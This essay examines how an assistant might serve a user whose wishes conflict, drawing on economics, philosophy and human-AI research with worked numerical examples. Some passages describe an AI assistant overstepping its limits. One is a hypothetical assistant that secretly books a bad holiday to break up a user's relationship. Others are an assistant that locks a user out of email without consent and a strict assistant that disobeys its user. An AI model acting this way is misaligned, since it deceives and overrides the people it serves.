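People often plan to do an unpleasant job and change their minds when the time comes. Economists explain this with *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a common model, a person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a number *β* between 0 and 1:

*value = u(today) + β × (u(tomorrow) + u(the day after) + …)*

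where *u* is how good or bad each day is for her. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in the last section, which stood for how reliably a person picks what is better for her.)

Suppose the editor's *β* is 0.6, and only she can do the index because she knows what readers will look up. Doing it on Tuesday lowers her utility by 5 that day and raises it by 7 on Wednesday.

| When she considers it | The work | The benefit | Total |
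|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Tuesday | −5 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | −0.8 |

So on Monday she plans to do the job on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she puts it off, although neither the job nor what she knows about it has changed. If she can wait another day, doing it on Wednesday looks worth 1.2, just as doing it on Tuesday did on Monday. She could go on like this for weeks, sincerely intending each day to start the next.

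*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence of present bias in how people schedule work, handle money and stick to medical treatment. It also lists other ways preferences shift without new facts. For example, hunger changes how patient people are, and choosing something can make them like it more.

There is a good case for serving the wish the editor had on Monday, which is probably the better guide to what she wants overall. She multiplied the work and the benefit by the same 0.6 that day, so her bias could not affect whether the total came out positive. Monday's plan could still be wrong, because people readily commit to effort they don't have to make yet, and on Tuesday she knows better how tired she is.

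Sometimes the assistant doesn't have to choose between the user's conflicting wishes. Suppose the index is due first thing on Wednesday, so Tuesday is her last chance to do it. She will do it then if the effort is less than 4.2. If the assistant sorts the page references beforehand and reduces the effort from 5 to 4, doing the job on Tuesday is worth 1.8 to her when she considers it on Monday and 0.2 when Tuesday comes, so on both days she wants to do it. Without the deadline, reducing the effort would not be enough, because on Tuesday she would value doing the job on Wednesday at 1.8, more than the 0.2 from doing it that day.

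### Ulysses and his crew

In other cases, no such compromise is available. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he signals to them to free him. They tie him tighter and release him only when the ship is out of earshot.

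If the crew had obeyed Ulysses at the mast, they would have gone against his earlier wish and probably died with him. They could disobey him with a clear conscience because he had foreseen the later wish and told them which one to follow. The editor told her assistant on Monday that she wanted to do the index, but she didn't tell it to make her do so regardless of what she said on Tuesday.

Odysseus's crew could help him only because they didn't have the same information he did. If they had heard the Sirens' song, they would have wanted what he wanted and steered for the rocks.

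### A person who isn't aligned with herself

*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most proposals for aligning AI neglect conflicts of this kind. In its model, a person has parts with different goals, a picture of the world that those parts share, and a process that turns their goals into action. One part of the editor wants to finish the index, and another wants to see her friends. "What she wants" could mean what each part wants, what the process produces, or what a better process would produce.

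An assistant that does what a user decides or asks for can neglect the wishes that lost out in her decision. In the essay's example, a user asks for help being more productive at work. The assistant reasons that friends, family, sports and art compete for her attention, and that she would work more if she stopped caring about them. It may understand that she doesn't really want to stop caring about them, but it obeys the request.

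An assistant can also serve the parts of a user directly, by working out what they would agree on if they had longer to think. Another user in the essay asks for a nice holiday destination for her and her partner. After simulating years of her inner dialogue, the assistant concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. It therefore books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel and a break-up.

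The essay also considers an assistant that learns a model of the whole person, including her parts and process, and then gives everything in the model more computing power. Values that are easy to represent or compute might then gain influence while the others lose it, so the outcome could depend more on the method than on what she originally wanted.

Both stories are more alarming because the assistant acts without telling the user its conclusions. It might be right about her relationship. But if it had told her what it thought and waited for an answer, she could have disagreed or asked it to stick to hotels.

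A more principled compromise between the parts can also go wrong. The essay cites a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If no other policy would look better to one party without looking worse to another, the machine's policy must over time favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes, a result the essay calls "somewhat cruel". Suppose part of the editor wants to write poetry and thinks a magazine will accept each poem with a probability of 0.5, while another part wants steady paid work and puts the probability at 0.1. The two parts start with equal weight, and then five magazines reject her. The hopeful part gave that outcome a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the cautious part gave it 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The wish for paid work would now count about 19 times as much as the wish to write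 poetry, although the rejections show nothing about how much she cares about poetry.

Conflicts between a user's wishes also create a problem for step 2 of the argument, which claims that perfect alignment means sameness. One question in the essay is whether a person would count as aligned with herself. If alignment means serving everything she cares about, the editor often would not count, since she puts off the index and neglects her friends. An exact duplicate would then not be perfectly aligned with her either. If step 2 were also true, nothing could be perfectly aligned with her, because only a duplicate could qualify.

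### What makes a trait a limitation?

The editor's poor proofreading at night is a limitation because it keeps her from getting the clean proofs she wants. But this definition gives two answers when her wishes conflict. She wants to rest on Tuesday and also to finish the index, and each wish gets in the way of the other. We need some way to decide which wish counts before we can call either one a limitation.

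In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed consulting an idealised version of the person. This version, A+, is the actual person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and a perfect grasp of how to achieve her ends. On his account, what is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to seek if A+ found herself in A's actual condition.

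Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids instead. But Lonnie-Plus would also take into account how distasteful Lonnie would find them, because Lonnie's tastes are among the facts that determine what is good for him.

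This suggests a rough test. A trait is a limitation if the idealised user would want it corrected or worked around, and a taste if she would accept it as part of what the user wants. The idealised editor would want somebody else to read the proofs at 11 p.m., but she would still want the prose to have short sentences. It is harder to predict what she would want done about the index, because she would correct for the present bias but might still want the editor to rest after a bad week.

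Some wishes fail the test because they rest on a mistake. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew it was a simple robot without consciousness. No such discovery seems likely to end the editor's liking for short sentences. Sobel points out in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* that even a philosopher who believes some things are good for people whatever they want should defer to their tastes in ice cream. The flavour that makes someone's life go better depends partly on the flavour she prefers.

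The philosopher David Enoch's objection to idealisation, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, helps explain the difference. Enoch compares idealisation to checking the batteries in a watch. We check them because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to check. Enoch concludes that someone who thinks a person's responses make things valuable has no obvious reason to correct those responses first.

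Philosophers dispute whether Enoch's objection defeats Railton's theory, but the comparison helps sort the editor's traits. A misprint is on the page whether or not she notices it, so her proofreading can be wrong and an assistant can improve on it. But whether short sentences please her depends on her response. Her lunch involves both, because she isn't mistaken in liking the sandwich, but she may be wrong in predicting that she would dislike the soup.

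### The squash player

Even if the idealised user knows best, an assistant that copies *her* could go wrong. *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik, 2017) recounts an example that the philosopher Michael Smith took from Gary Watson. A man loses a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But while he is this angry, he may hit his opponent if he goes near him, so he should walk away and cool off.

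On what Smith calls the *example model*, a person should do what his ideal self would do in his place. On the *advice model*, he should do what his ideal self would advise him to do, given what he is actually like. The two models differ for a man who reasons badly and could take a course in logic. His ideal self would not need the course but would advise him to take it.

The advice model suits an assistant whenever its plans depend on how the user will behave. The ideal editor never procrastinates, so an assistant that planned the real editor's week as the ideal editor would plan her own might leave the whole index to the last possible day. An assistant that took the ideal editor's advice would have the real editor start early and leave some slack. The example model works for jobs the assistant carries out alone, such as reading the proofs as the ideal editor would, because nobody's temper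 or tiredness affects the work.

Critics of the advice model have mostly objected to it as a theory of what gives people reasons to act. Robert Johnson imagines a man who wakes up believing he is James Bond. His ideal self would advise him to see a doctor, but he can't act on that advice for the right reason, because he can't recognise that anything is wrong with him. Sušnik asks why the adviser has to be one's own ideal self, if anyone as well informed and clear-headed could give the same advice. This is a problem for a theory that tries to derive a person's reasons from her own desires, but it supports using the model for an assistant, which can advise the editor well without being any version of her, provided it knows what she cares about.

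A more basic worry is that no adviser could know enough. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to base a person's well-being on the preferences she would have if fully informed. As *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument, the adviser would have to compare all the lives a person might lead, and some of what matters about a life can be known only by living it. If the adviser lived these lives one after another, her memories of earlier lives would change the later ones. Once she had been famous, for example, she could never find out what a quiet life is like for someone who has never been famous. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would judge them from different points of view, and her judgements might conflict.

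Another philosopher, Connie Rosati, objected in 1995 that no single person could take in so many perspectives, and that anyone who did might be too unlike the original person to speak for her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says the intuition behind theories like Railton's is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals completely alien to her own. Perfect information might give the adviser goals that are just as alien to the person being advised.

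These objections are strongest against a theory that must rank whole lives correctly. Gwern, who wrote the LessWrong post, replies that much of Sobel's argument fails if the adviser is allowed to make mistakes. An assistant also needs far less information than ranking whole lives would require. To advise Lonnie, it has to know what milk does to a dehydrated person, and to plan the editor's week, it has to know how long an index takes. The objections are more serious if the editor asks whether to give up editing and become a poet, and the assistant should then probably be much less confident about what her ideal self would say.

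### Is caution a mistake?

Attitudes to risk are a hard case for any test of which wishes an assistant should serve. An assistant that booked restaurants or invested savings would have to take some attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses whether a person's caution is a strategy for getting what she values or something she values in itself.

In one of its examples, Kate can try a popular new restaurant that takes no bookings, with a 50% chance of getting a table, or reserve one at a mediocre restaurant. She would enjoy the new restaurant more than twice as much, but she books the mediocre one to be safe. If dinner at the new restaurant is worth 10 to her, dinner at the mediocre one 4, and a failed attempt nothing, then the gamble is worth 5 on average, and she gives up 1 on average by playing safe.

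If Kate's caution is only a strategy for getting good dinners, it works badly over many evenings. Over 100 evenings, the old restaurant gives her a total of 400. The new one would give her about 500, with about a 2% chance of less than 400. An assistant could show her these figures, and if she changed her mind, her caution would look like a limitation. But she may hate standing in the street not knowing whether she will eat. In that case, the figures leave out part of what she cares about, and the assistant should book the old restaurant.

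Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's pension and wins. The client seems to have lost nothing she valued if her caution was only a strategy, but if she values not having such risks taken with her money, she has lost something even though she is richer. According to the paper, the adviser might have wronged her in either case, for instance by acting without her informed consent.

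Deferring to the client doesn't always settle the matter, because her attitudes can conflict too. She may want to avoid losses this year and also to avoid being poor when she retires. The paper reproduces figures from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab for what $10,000 invested in 1970 would have become by 2014.

| Portfolio | Final value | Largest loss along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
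| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Someone who chose the conservative portfolio to avoid bad years would have ended up with less than half as much as someone who chose the aggressive one. A client can use the table to see what her caution might cost before she decides, though it can't show which of the two chose better.

The paper also distinguishes AI systems that represent a person from those a person uses as tools. If an assistant sends emails and arranges meetings in the editor's name, it should take roughly the risks she would, because other people will treat its actions as hers. An investment tool doesn't act in anyone's name, so its designers can set its level of risk based on what works and let users choose among several versions.

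When an assistant doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. If the seatbelts in the back of a car are broken, she argues, the driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the belts first and be late. The paper questions whether this intuition applies to money, where too much caution deprives people of gains that may matter to them as much as losses do.

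### When the user says she has changed

People's long-term wishes also change, and an assistant that advises someone for years has to keep up with those changes. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* calls this difficulty the "anchoring problem". Its author, Benjamin Lang, imagines an adviser with one model of the person its user is and another of the person she wants to be. The adviser gives the advice it expects to narrow the gap between the two.

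Suppose an assistant's user once wanted to be a vegetarian, and a host offers her meat. The assistant reminds her of her ideal, and she replies that it isn't hers. The assistant may have been wrong about her values from the start, or she may have changed them. She may also still hold them and be disowning them because the meat smells good. An assistant that "drops anchor" keeps to the values she started with and may hold her to ones she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says and may help her talk herself out of anything difficult, which would be a kind of sycophancy.

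Lang suggests that the adviser look for clues in what the user says and feels. A user who says she *never* cared about vegetarianism is suggesting that the model of her is wrong, while one who says she *no longer* cares is claiming to have changed. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests weakness of will. If the old ideal now feels foreign to her, that suggests a real change. But these clues can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he sincerely believes it is wrong, but he is right to help.

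Lang proposes that the user and the adviser reason together. If the user announces a large, sudden change in her values without much explanation, the adviser asks for more, perhaps by reminding her of earlier occasions when an ideal seemed too demanding and she lived up to it. She only has to show that the new values are now hers, not that they are good. The adviser can decline to update its model of her until it is convinced, but it can't veto what she does.

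This seems reasonable for someone who has been a vegetarian for ten years. But having to defend a change of sandwich would be intolerable for the editor, so the amount of questioning should depend on what is at stake. Lang also admits that the process could distort what it is supposed to measure. People tend to trust machines too much, and a user who believes her adviser's account of her values may come to fit it.

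### What a good assistant does instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that cases like these leave preference matching without a clear target. An assistant could aim for what its user would want if she were better informed, but people's wishes sometimes change without their learning anything new. If it serves whatever she wants at the moment, it may have an incentive to shift her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. It could average her wishes over her lifetime, but someone would have to decide how much her wishes at 30 should count against those at 70. The paper instead proposes the role of a good assistant as the standard.

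Under the proposed standard, a good assistant is unsure what its user wants and is wary of assuming that her preferences in one setting apply in another. It recognises that some options may not be comparable. If the editor can't decide between her job and her poetry, it helps her understand both and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It also leaves room for her values to change, without manipulating them.

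The standard fits the holiday example well, since no good human assistant would secretly sabotage a client's trip. It helps less with the index, because some excellent assistants nag their employers and others never would. Whether nagging is better depends on what the employer has asked for. The paper leaves the details of the role for society to decide.

### Paternalism

An assistant that acts on anything other than its user's present wish may be accused of paternalism. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites an influential definition of paternalism as interfering with a person's autonomy, without her consent, in the belief that this will benefit her. Ulysses's crew interfered with him for his own good, but he had consented. An assistant that tells the editor she has put off the index for three weeks is also acting for her good, but she can ignore the reminder. If the assistant locked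 her out of her email without her consent until she started work, it would meet the whole definition.

She could give that agreement in advance, for example by telling the assistant on Monday to block her email the next day until she finishes the index, and to ignore any request to unblock it. This settles which wish wins in the situation she has foreseen, but not what should happen if her father goes into hospital on Tuesday and she needs her email for a reason unrelated to present bias. Ulysses took a similar risk. If he had seen a fire on the ship and signalled to warn the crew, they would have tied him tighter, because the wax that blocked out the song would also have stopped them from hearing his explanation.

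Advance consent therefore works best when it covers a specific temptation for a short time and leaves a way out. The assistant could give the email back ten minutes after she asks for it, since many temptations pass in that time and most emergencies can wait that long. Unlimited consent is much harder to defend. Lang compares handing over one's judgement to a dictatorial AI with selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought self-defeating.

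Without prior consent, advising a user is easier to justify than overriding them, partly because advice leaves the decision with the person whose life it is. Advice also limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant is right in 80% of its disagreements with the editor. She takes its advice in 60% of the cases where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. She gains 1 by following correct advice and loses *c* by following wrong advice.

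| | Average gain | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 0.8 − 0.2*c* | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Advice | 0.48 − 0.02*c* | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Overriding the user works better when mistakes do little harm, because she ignores a lot of good advice. Advising her works better once a mistake does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct intervention does good. The table also leaves out what the assistant can learn from giving advice. When she rejects it, she may explain why, and the assistant can use the explanation next time.

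The editor can set most of the limits on which choices her assistant will go along with, preferably when she isn't tired or tempted. Developers set the outer limits, partly through the rules they publish for their models. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses, for example, whether it would be responsible to offer a financial assistant that might put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets. Refusing to build one would be paternalistic, though perhaps justified. Refusing to let a self-driving car go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit is easier to defend, because it also protects other people.

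Advice does not work on someone with a delusion, such as a man who thinks he is James Bond. Overriding his wishes may be right, but most societies reserve that power for people such as doctors and judges, and let him challenge their decisions. An assistant that noticed his delusion would have a strong reason to call a doctor, but a much weaker reason to confine him itself.

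## When does a helper who differs from the user do better than one who matches?

Advice is worth having only if the adviser sometimes notices what the user has missed. How often that happens depends on how good the adviser is and how much their mistakes overlap with the user's.

Suppose a writer misses 20% of the mistakes in her drafts and then gives each draft to a checker.

| Checker | Mistakes he misses | Mistakes left in the draft |
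|---|---|---|
| Has exactly her blind spots | 20% | 20% |
| Equally good, but misses mistakes independently of her | 20% | 4% |
| Worse than she is, but independent | 40% | 8% |

The worst of the three readers misses twice as many mistakes as the writer does, but he still catches 60% of the ones she misses, while the reader who shares her blind spots catches none of them.

Most real checkers share some of a writer's blind spots. If she misses a share *w* of the mistakes, he misses a share *c*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

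*share left = wc + r × √(w(1 − w) × c(1 − c))*

If two readers each miss 20% of mistakes, the share they both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. Once *r* is above 0.25, the writer would do better with the careless but independent checker. A very accurate checker doesn't need to be independent, though. One who misses only 3% of mistakes leaves at most 3% in the draft, even if the writer missed all of those too.

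All the checkers share the writer's aim of removing mistakes. They help her by differing from her in the errors they make and in their ability.

### When two answers conflict

A writer can usually recognise a misprint once someone points it out, but in other decisions two people give different answers and neither can easily tell who is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how best to combine such answers. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 images. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

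People and networks found different pictures hard. The correlation between a person's judgements and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. A person paired with a network could therefore do better than two people or two networks, even when one partner was less accurate than the other.

A simplified form of their theory shows how much a partner adds. Let *d* be how strongly a judge's impressions favour the right answer, relative to the noise in them. If two judges have strengths *d₁* and *d₂*, and the correlation between their noise is *ρ*, then the best way of combining them has strength

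*D = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))*

The table applies this to a person with a strength of 1. It uses the same correlations as the researchers' predictions, 0.62 between two people and 0.33 between a person and a network.

| Partner | Partner's strength | Correlation | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Another person | 1 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Equally good network | 1 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
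| Somewhat worse network | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| Much worse network | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

A network four fifths as strong as the person is about as useful to her as a second, equally strong person. But a much weaker network adds almost nothing, however different its errors are. By the same formula, and with a correlation of 0.71 between networks, a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks only if the network is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the person. Steyvers and colleagues also found a fairly narrow band in their data. AlexNet, one of the weaker networks, sometimes fell outside it, and in those cases a person did better with another person.

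Combining two partners' answers also requires a way to judge which partner to trust on each picture. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the statistical model used both partners' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to get wrong, and 63.6% of the time without any of that information. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) sets out similar requirements for people working with language models. Each partner should be more confident when it is more likely to be right, and the two should make different errors.

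Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and "as independent as possible from human judgment". They point out that this conflicts with the goal of building models that process information as people do. A personal version of Maia would be a bad choice for checking its player's moves because it repeats her blunders.

### When the user has to choose

A user normally has to weigh her assistant's answer against her own without a statistical model, and she often does it badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

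| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Which of the first two rows matters more depends on what the user could do instead. If she has to make the decision herself, an assistant usually helps. If she could hand the job over completely, she would on average have done better to leave it to whichever of the two was better at it. (The gain for creating content is uncertain, since it rests on only 34 results and could be zero.)

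The review describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, both with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

If the errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People captured most of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. If they are right, people are worse at using AI help on the tasks where they most need it, and the average from these experiments is probably too favourable to human-AI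 combinations in any task where AI has overtaken people since 2023.

Practice with feedback may improve how well people and AI perform together. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks in which participants never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and the AI's explanations of its answers, *g* for the human–AI pair against the better of the two alone was +0.30, compared with −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback.

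The difference is large, but the positive figure is based on only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies could explain the gain. Still, it is plausible that people need to see an adviser be right and wrong before they know when to listen. An editor who later learns which of her assistant's corrections the author accepted gets much more practice than the people in most of these experiments.

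People can also give an AI's agreement too much weight. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse what they call correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest on some of the same evidence. Suppose the editor has no idea whether a date in a manuscript is right, and an encyclopedia makes her 75% sure that it is. Her assistant then checks the same encyclopedia and confirms the date. She should still be 75% sure. If she counts the assistant as a second independent source, she multiplies her odds of 3 to 1 by another 3 and becomes 90% sure.

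An assistant that matched the user perfectly would agree with her about every date, and each agreement might make her more confident but no more accurate. It could therefore be worse than no assistant at all for checking her work.

### A recommender that disagrees about second place

An assistant can sometimes help its user by ranking the options differently from her. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, by Jiaxin Song and colleagues, describes a traveller, Alice, choosing among three routes. Only her favourite, route 1, has any value to her, but 10% of the time she wrongly ranks route 2 above it, so on her own she picks the right route 90% of the time. A map app can narrow the choice to two routes. If the app ranks the routes as she does, it shows her routes 1 and 2, and she is still right only 90% of the time. If it ranks route 3 second, it shows her routes 1 and 3, which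 she never confuses, so she always picks route 1.

In the general model, the person and the algorithm each have a true ranking of the options but may misjudge it on any given occasion. The algorithm shows the few options that it ranks highest, and she picks the one that looks best to her. Song and colleagues take an algorithm that agrees with her about a pair of options and compare it with one that is identical except that it swaps them. They prove that the swap makes her less likely to end up with the better option of the pair and more likely to end up with any of the others. It follows that:

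- the swap helps her if the two options are the ones she values least;
- the swap harms her if one of them is her favourite and the other is worth less to her.

When only a user's favourite option has any value, the best algorithm puts it first and lists everything else in the reverse of her order. This fills the rest of the menu with options she can easily reject. The worst algorithm starts with her second choice, continues down her list and puts her favourite last.

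The case for disagreement weakens when second place is worth something. Suppose route 1 is worth 10 to Alice and route 3 nothing, and that she also mistakes route 3 for route 1 2% of the time. (In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of noisy ranking that the paper uses, a 10% chance of confusing neighbouring options implies about this figure for options two places apart.)

| Value of route 2 | Average value if the app shows 1 and 2 | Average value if it shows 1 and 3 |
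|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

In the last row, the app that agrees with Alice is slightly better because she loses so little by taking route 2. Song and colleagues reach similar conclusions for longer lists. A swap is most likely to help when a third option is far more valuable than either of the two swapped options, the user is reasonably accurate, and the two options are some way apart in her ranking. It tends to harm her when she is very unreliable or when both options are near the top. Between these cases, there may be no fixed answer. In one example with ten options, the better of two algorithms for the user depended on how accurate she and the algorithms were.

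Even the helpful app ranks the same route first as Alice does and differs from her only on which route is second. An app that could show only one route would not need to differ from her, since it could show her route 1.

The advantage also depends on the app automatically showing the top two routes on its list. An assistant that wanted exactly what Alice wants, and knew that she confuses routes 1 and 2, would leave out route 2. It would differ from her in knowing about a mistake that she doesn't notice herself making. So the theorem shows that a menu shouldn't always follow the user's ranking, which is a much weaker claim than that the assistant should want something different from what the user wants.

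Song and colleagues suggest that designers should perhaps not always personalise, and that users may sometimes want to turn personalisation down. But not every kind of disagreement would help Alice. An app that ranked the three routes at random would show her routes 1 and 2, routes 1 and 3, or routes 2 and 3 equally often. She would reach route 1 in 90%, 100% and 0% of those cases respectively, or about 63% of the time, which is much worse than choosing alone. To gain from disagreement, she needs an app whose particular mistakes make her more likely to reach route 1.

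An algorithm that serves many people will inevitably disagree with some of them. The researchers tested this with about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They added simulated noise to people's choices and offered everyone the same three of five kinds. Beyond a certain point, the more accurately people could identify what they liked, the smaller the share who gained from the short menu, since people who know their own tastes have less to gain from having others narrow their choices.

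### An adviser who thinks she is wrong

Economists have also found that an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker may work harder. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the two want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts.

Suppose the editor has to decide how many copies of a book to print. She and her adviser both want the print run to match sales, but he expects the book to sell 1,000 more copies than she does. He can look for evidence, such as sales of similar books, but this takes effort, and she can't see how hard he looks. He can hide any evidence he finds, but he can't make it up.

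Count copies in thousands, and let the loss to each of them be the square of the gap between the print run and sales. Let *μ* be their difference of opinion, *σ²* the uncertainty each of them has about sales, and *ρ* the weight, between 0 and 1, that they would both give to new evidence. If she will see whatever he finds, then finding something is worth this much to him:

*benefit = ρσ² + (1 − (1 − ρ)²) × μ²*

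The first term is the benefit of knowing more, which any adviser gets. The second is the benefit of persuading her, which is zero for an adviser who agrees with her. If *σ²* is 1 and *ρ* is a half, an adviser who shares her opinion gains 0.5 from finding evidence, and one who disagrees by 1,000 copies gains 1.25.

If the adviser can withhold the evidence, he has a further reason to look for it. When he reports nothing, the editor suspects him of hiding disappointing figures and prints fewer copies, so the adviser would rather find something to report.

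The suspicion is justified, and this is the drawback of choosing him. He will conceal mildly disappointing evidence, because it would lead her to print fewer copies than he thinks right. He would still show her disastrous figures, since he doesn't want a warehouse full of unsold books either. Che and Kartik show that if the adviser's effort were fixed, she would do best with one who shared her opinion and hid nothing. They also prove that when he chooses how much effort to make, a small difference of opinion is better than none, because he then hides very little and she gains more from his extra effort than she loses from what he hides.

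A small difference in aims need not help in the same way. Suppose an adviser shares the editor's forecast but likes large print runs. He doesn't expect new evidence to bring her closer to the number he wants, so the prospect of persuading her doesn't motivate him. In a numerical example in the paper, the decision maker was at first worse off as the adviser's preferences moved away from hers, and she did better than with a matching adviser only when the gap was large.

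All this assumes that looking for evidence is a burden to the adviser, and that the editor can neither see his effort nor pay for it directly. Both assumptions fit a human consultant on a fixed fee well. A serving assistant doesn't find the work a burden, so it doesn't need an argument to motivate it. If it searches as thoroughly as the editor asks, its effort is in effect fixed, and in the model, she then does better with an assistant that starts from her beliefs. That assistant would still bring her evidence she didn't have.

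Che and Kartik also recommend that the decision maker keep the final say. If the adviser could set the print run himself, he would have nobody to persuade and less reason to look for evidence.

### A deputy with stricter priorities

The clearest case for an assistant with different aims comes from monetary policy. Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can do better with a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

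Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, inflation above that level makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a central bank that values jobs is tempted to allow it. But people anticipate this and agree on higher wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no more jobs on average.

In a simplified version of the model, employment is

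*y = π − πᵉ + u*

where *π* is inflation, *πᵉ* is the inflation that people expected and *u* is a random shock. Society would like employment to be at some level *k* above normal and inflation to be zero, so its loss is (*y* − *k*)² + *π*². The banker minimises (*y* − *k*)² + *wπ*², where *w* is the weight he puts on inflation. People then expect inflation of *k/w*, which falls as *w* rises. The table sets *k* and the variance of the shocks to 1.

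| Banker | Average inflation | Variance of employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's priorities (*w* = 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Stricter (*w* = 3) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| Much stricter (*w* = 10) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.84 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Shares society's weights, but aims for inflation of −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

A central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does can serve it better than one who shares its priorities. A stricter banker lowers inflation but does less to protect employment when a shock hits, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. His later paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, gives the example of a country preparing for war that needs unexpected inflation to reduce the real value of its debts. A banker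 who cared only about inflation would refuse, which could do the country great harm.

The last row of the table shows that the size of this drawback depends on how the banker's aims differ. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that a banker who weighs jobs and inflation as society does, but aims for lower inflation than society wants, counteracts the temptation without neglecting employment, at least in economies where changes in employment don't persist from one period to the next. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, reply that extra weight on inflation is still useful if people learn something about the coming shock before they sign their wage contracts, because the temptation then varies and a fixed target can't cancel it.

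Rogoff's result holds only if other people can predict what the decision maker will do and the decision maker can't make a believable promise to do otherwise. Both conditions can hold for a single user. Suppose the editor's authors deliver late because they know she always grants extensions. She could have their requests handled by an assistant that gives deadlines more weight than she does. The authors might then deliver on time, and she would be better off than with an assistant as lenient as she is. But the stricter assistant might also refuse an extension to an author whose mother had just died.

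The arrangement fails if the editor can easily overrule the assistant, because the authors will just phone her. Critics made the same objection to independent central banks, and Rogoff conceded that nobody could dismiss it lightly. They argued that the bank is a "mere veil" because the government will overrule it whenever the two really disagree. A strict assistant is therefore useful to the editor only if it will sometimes disobey her, which carries risks.

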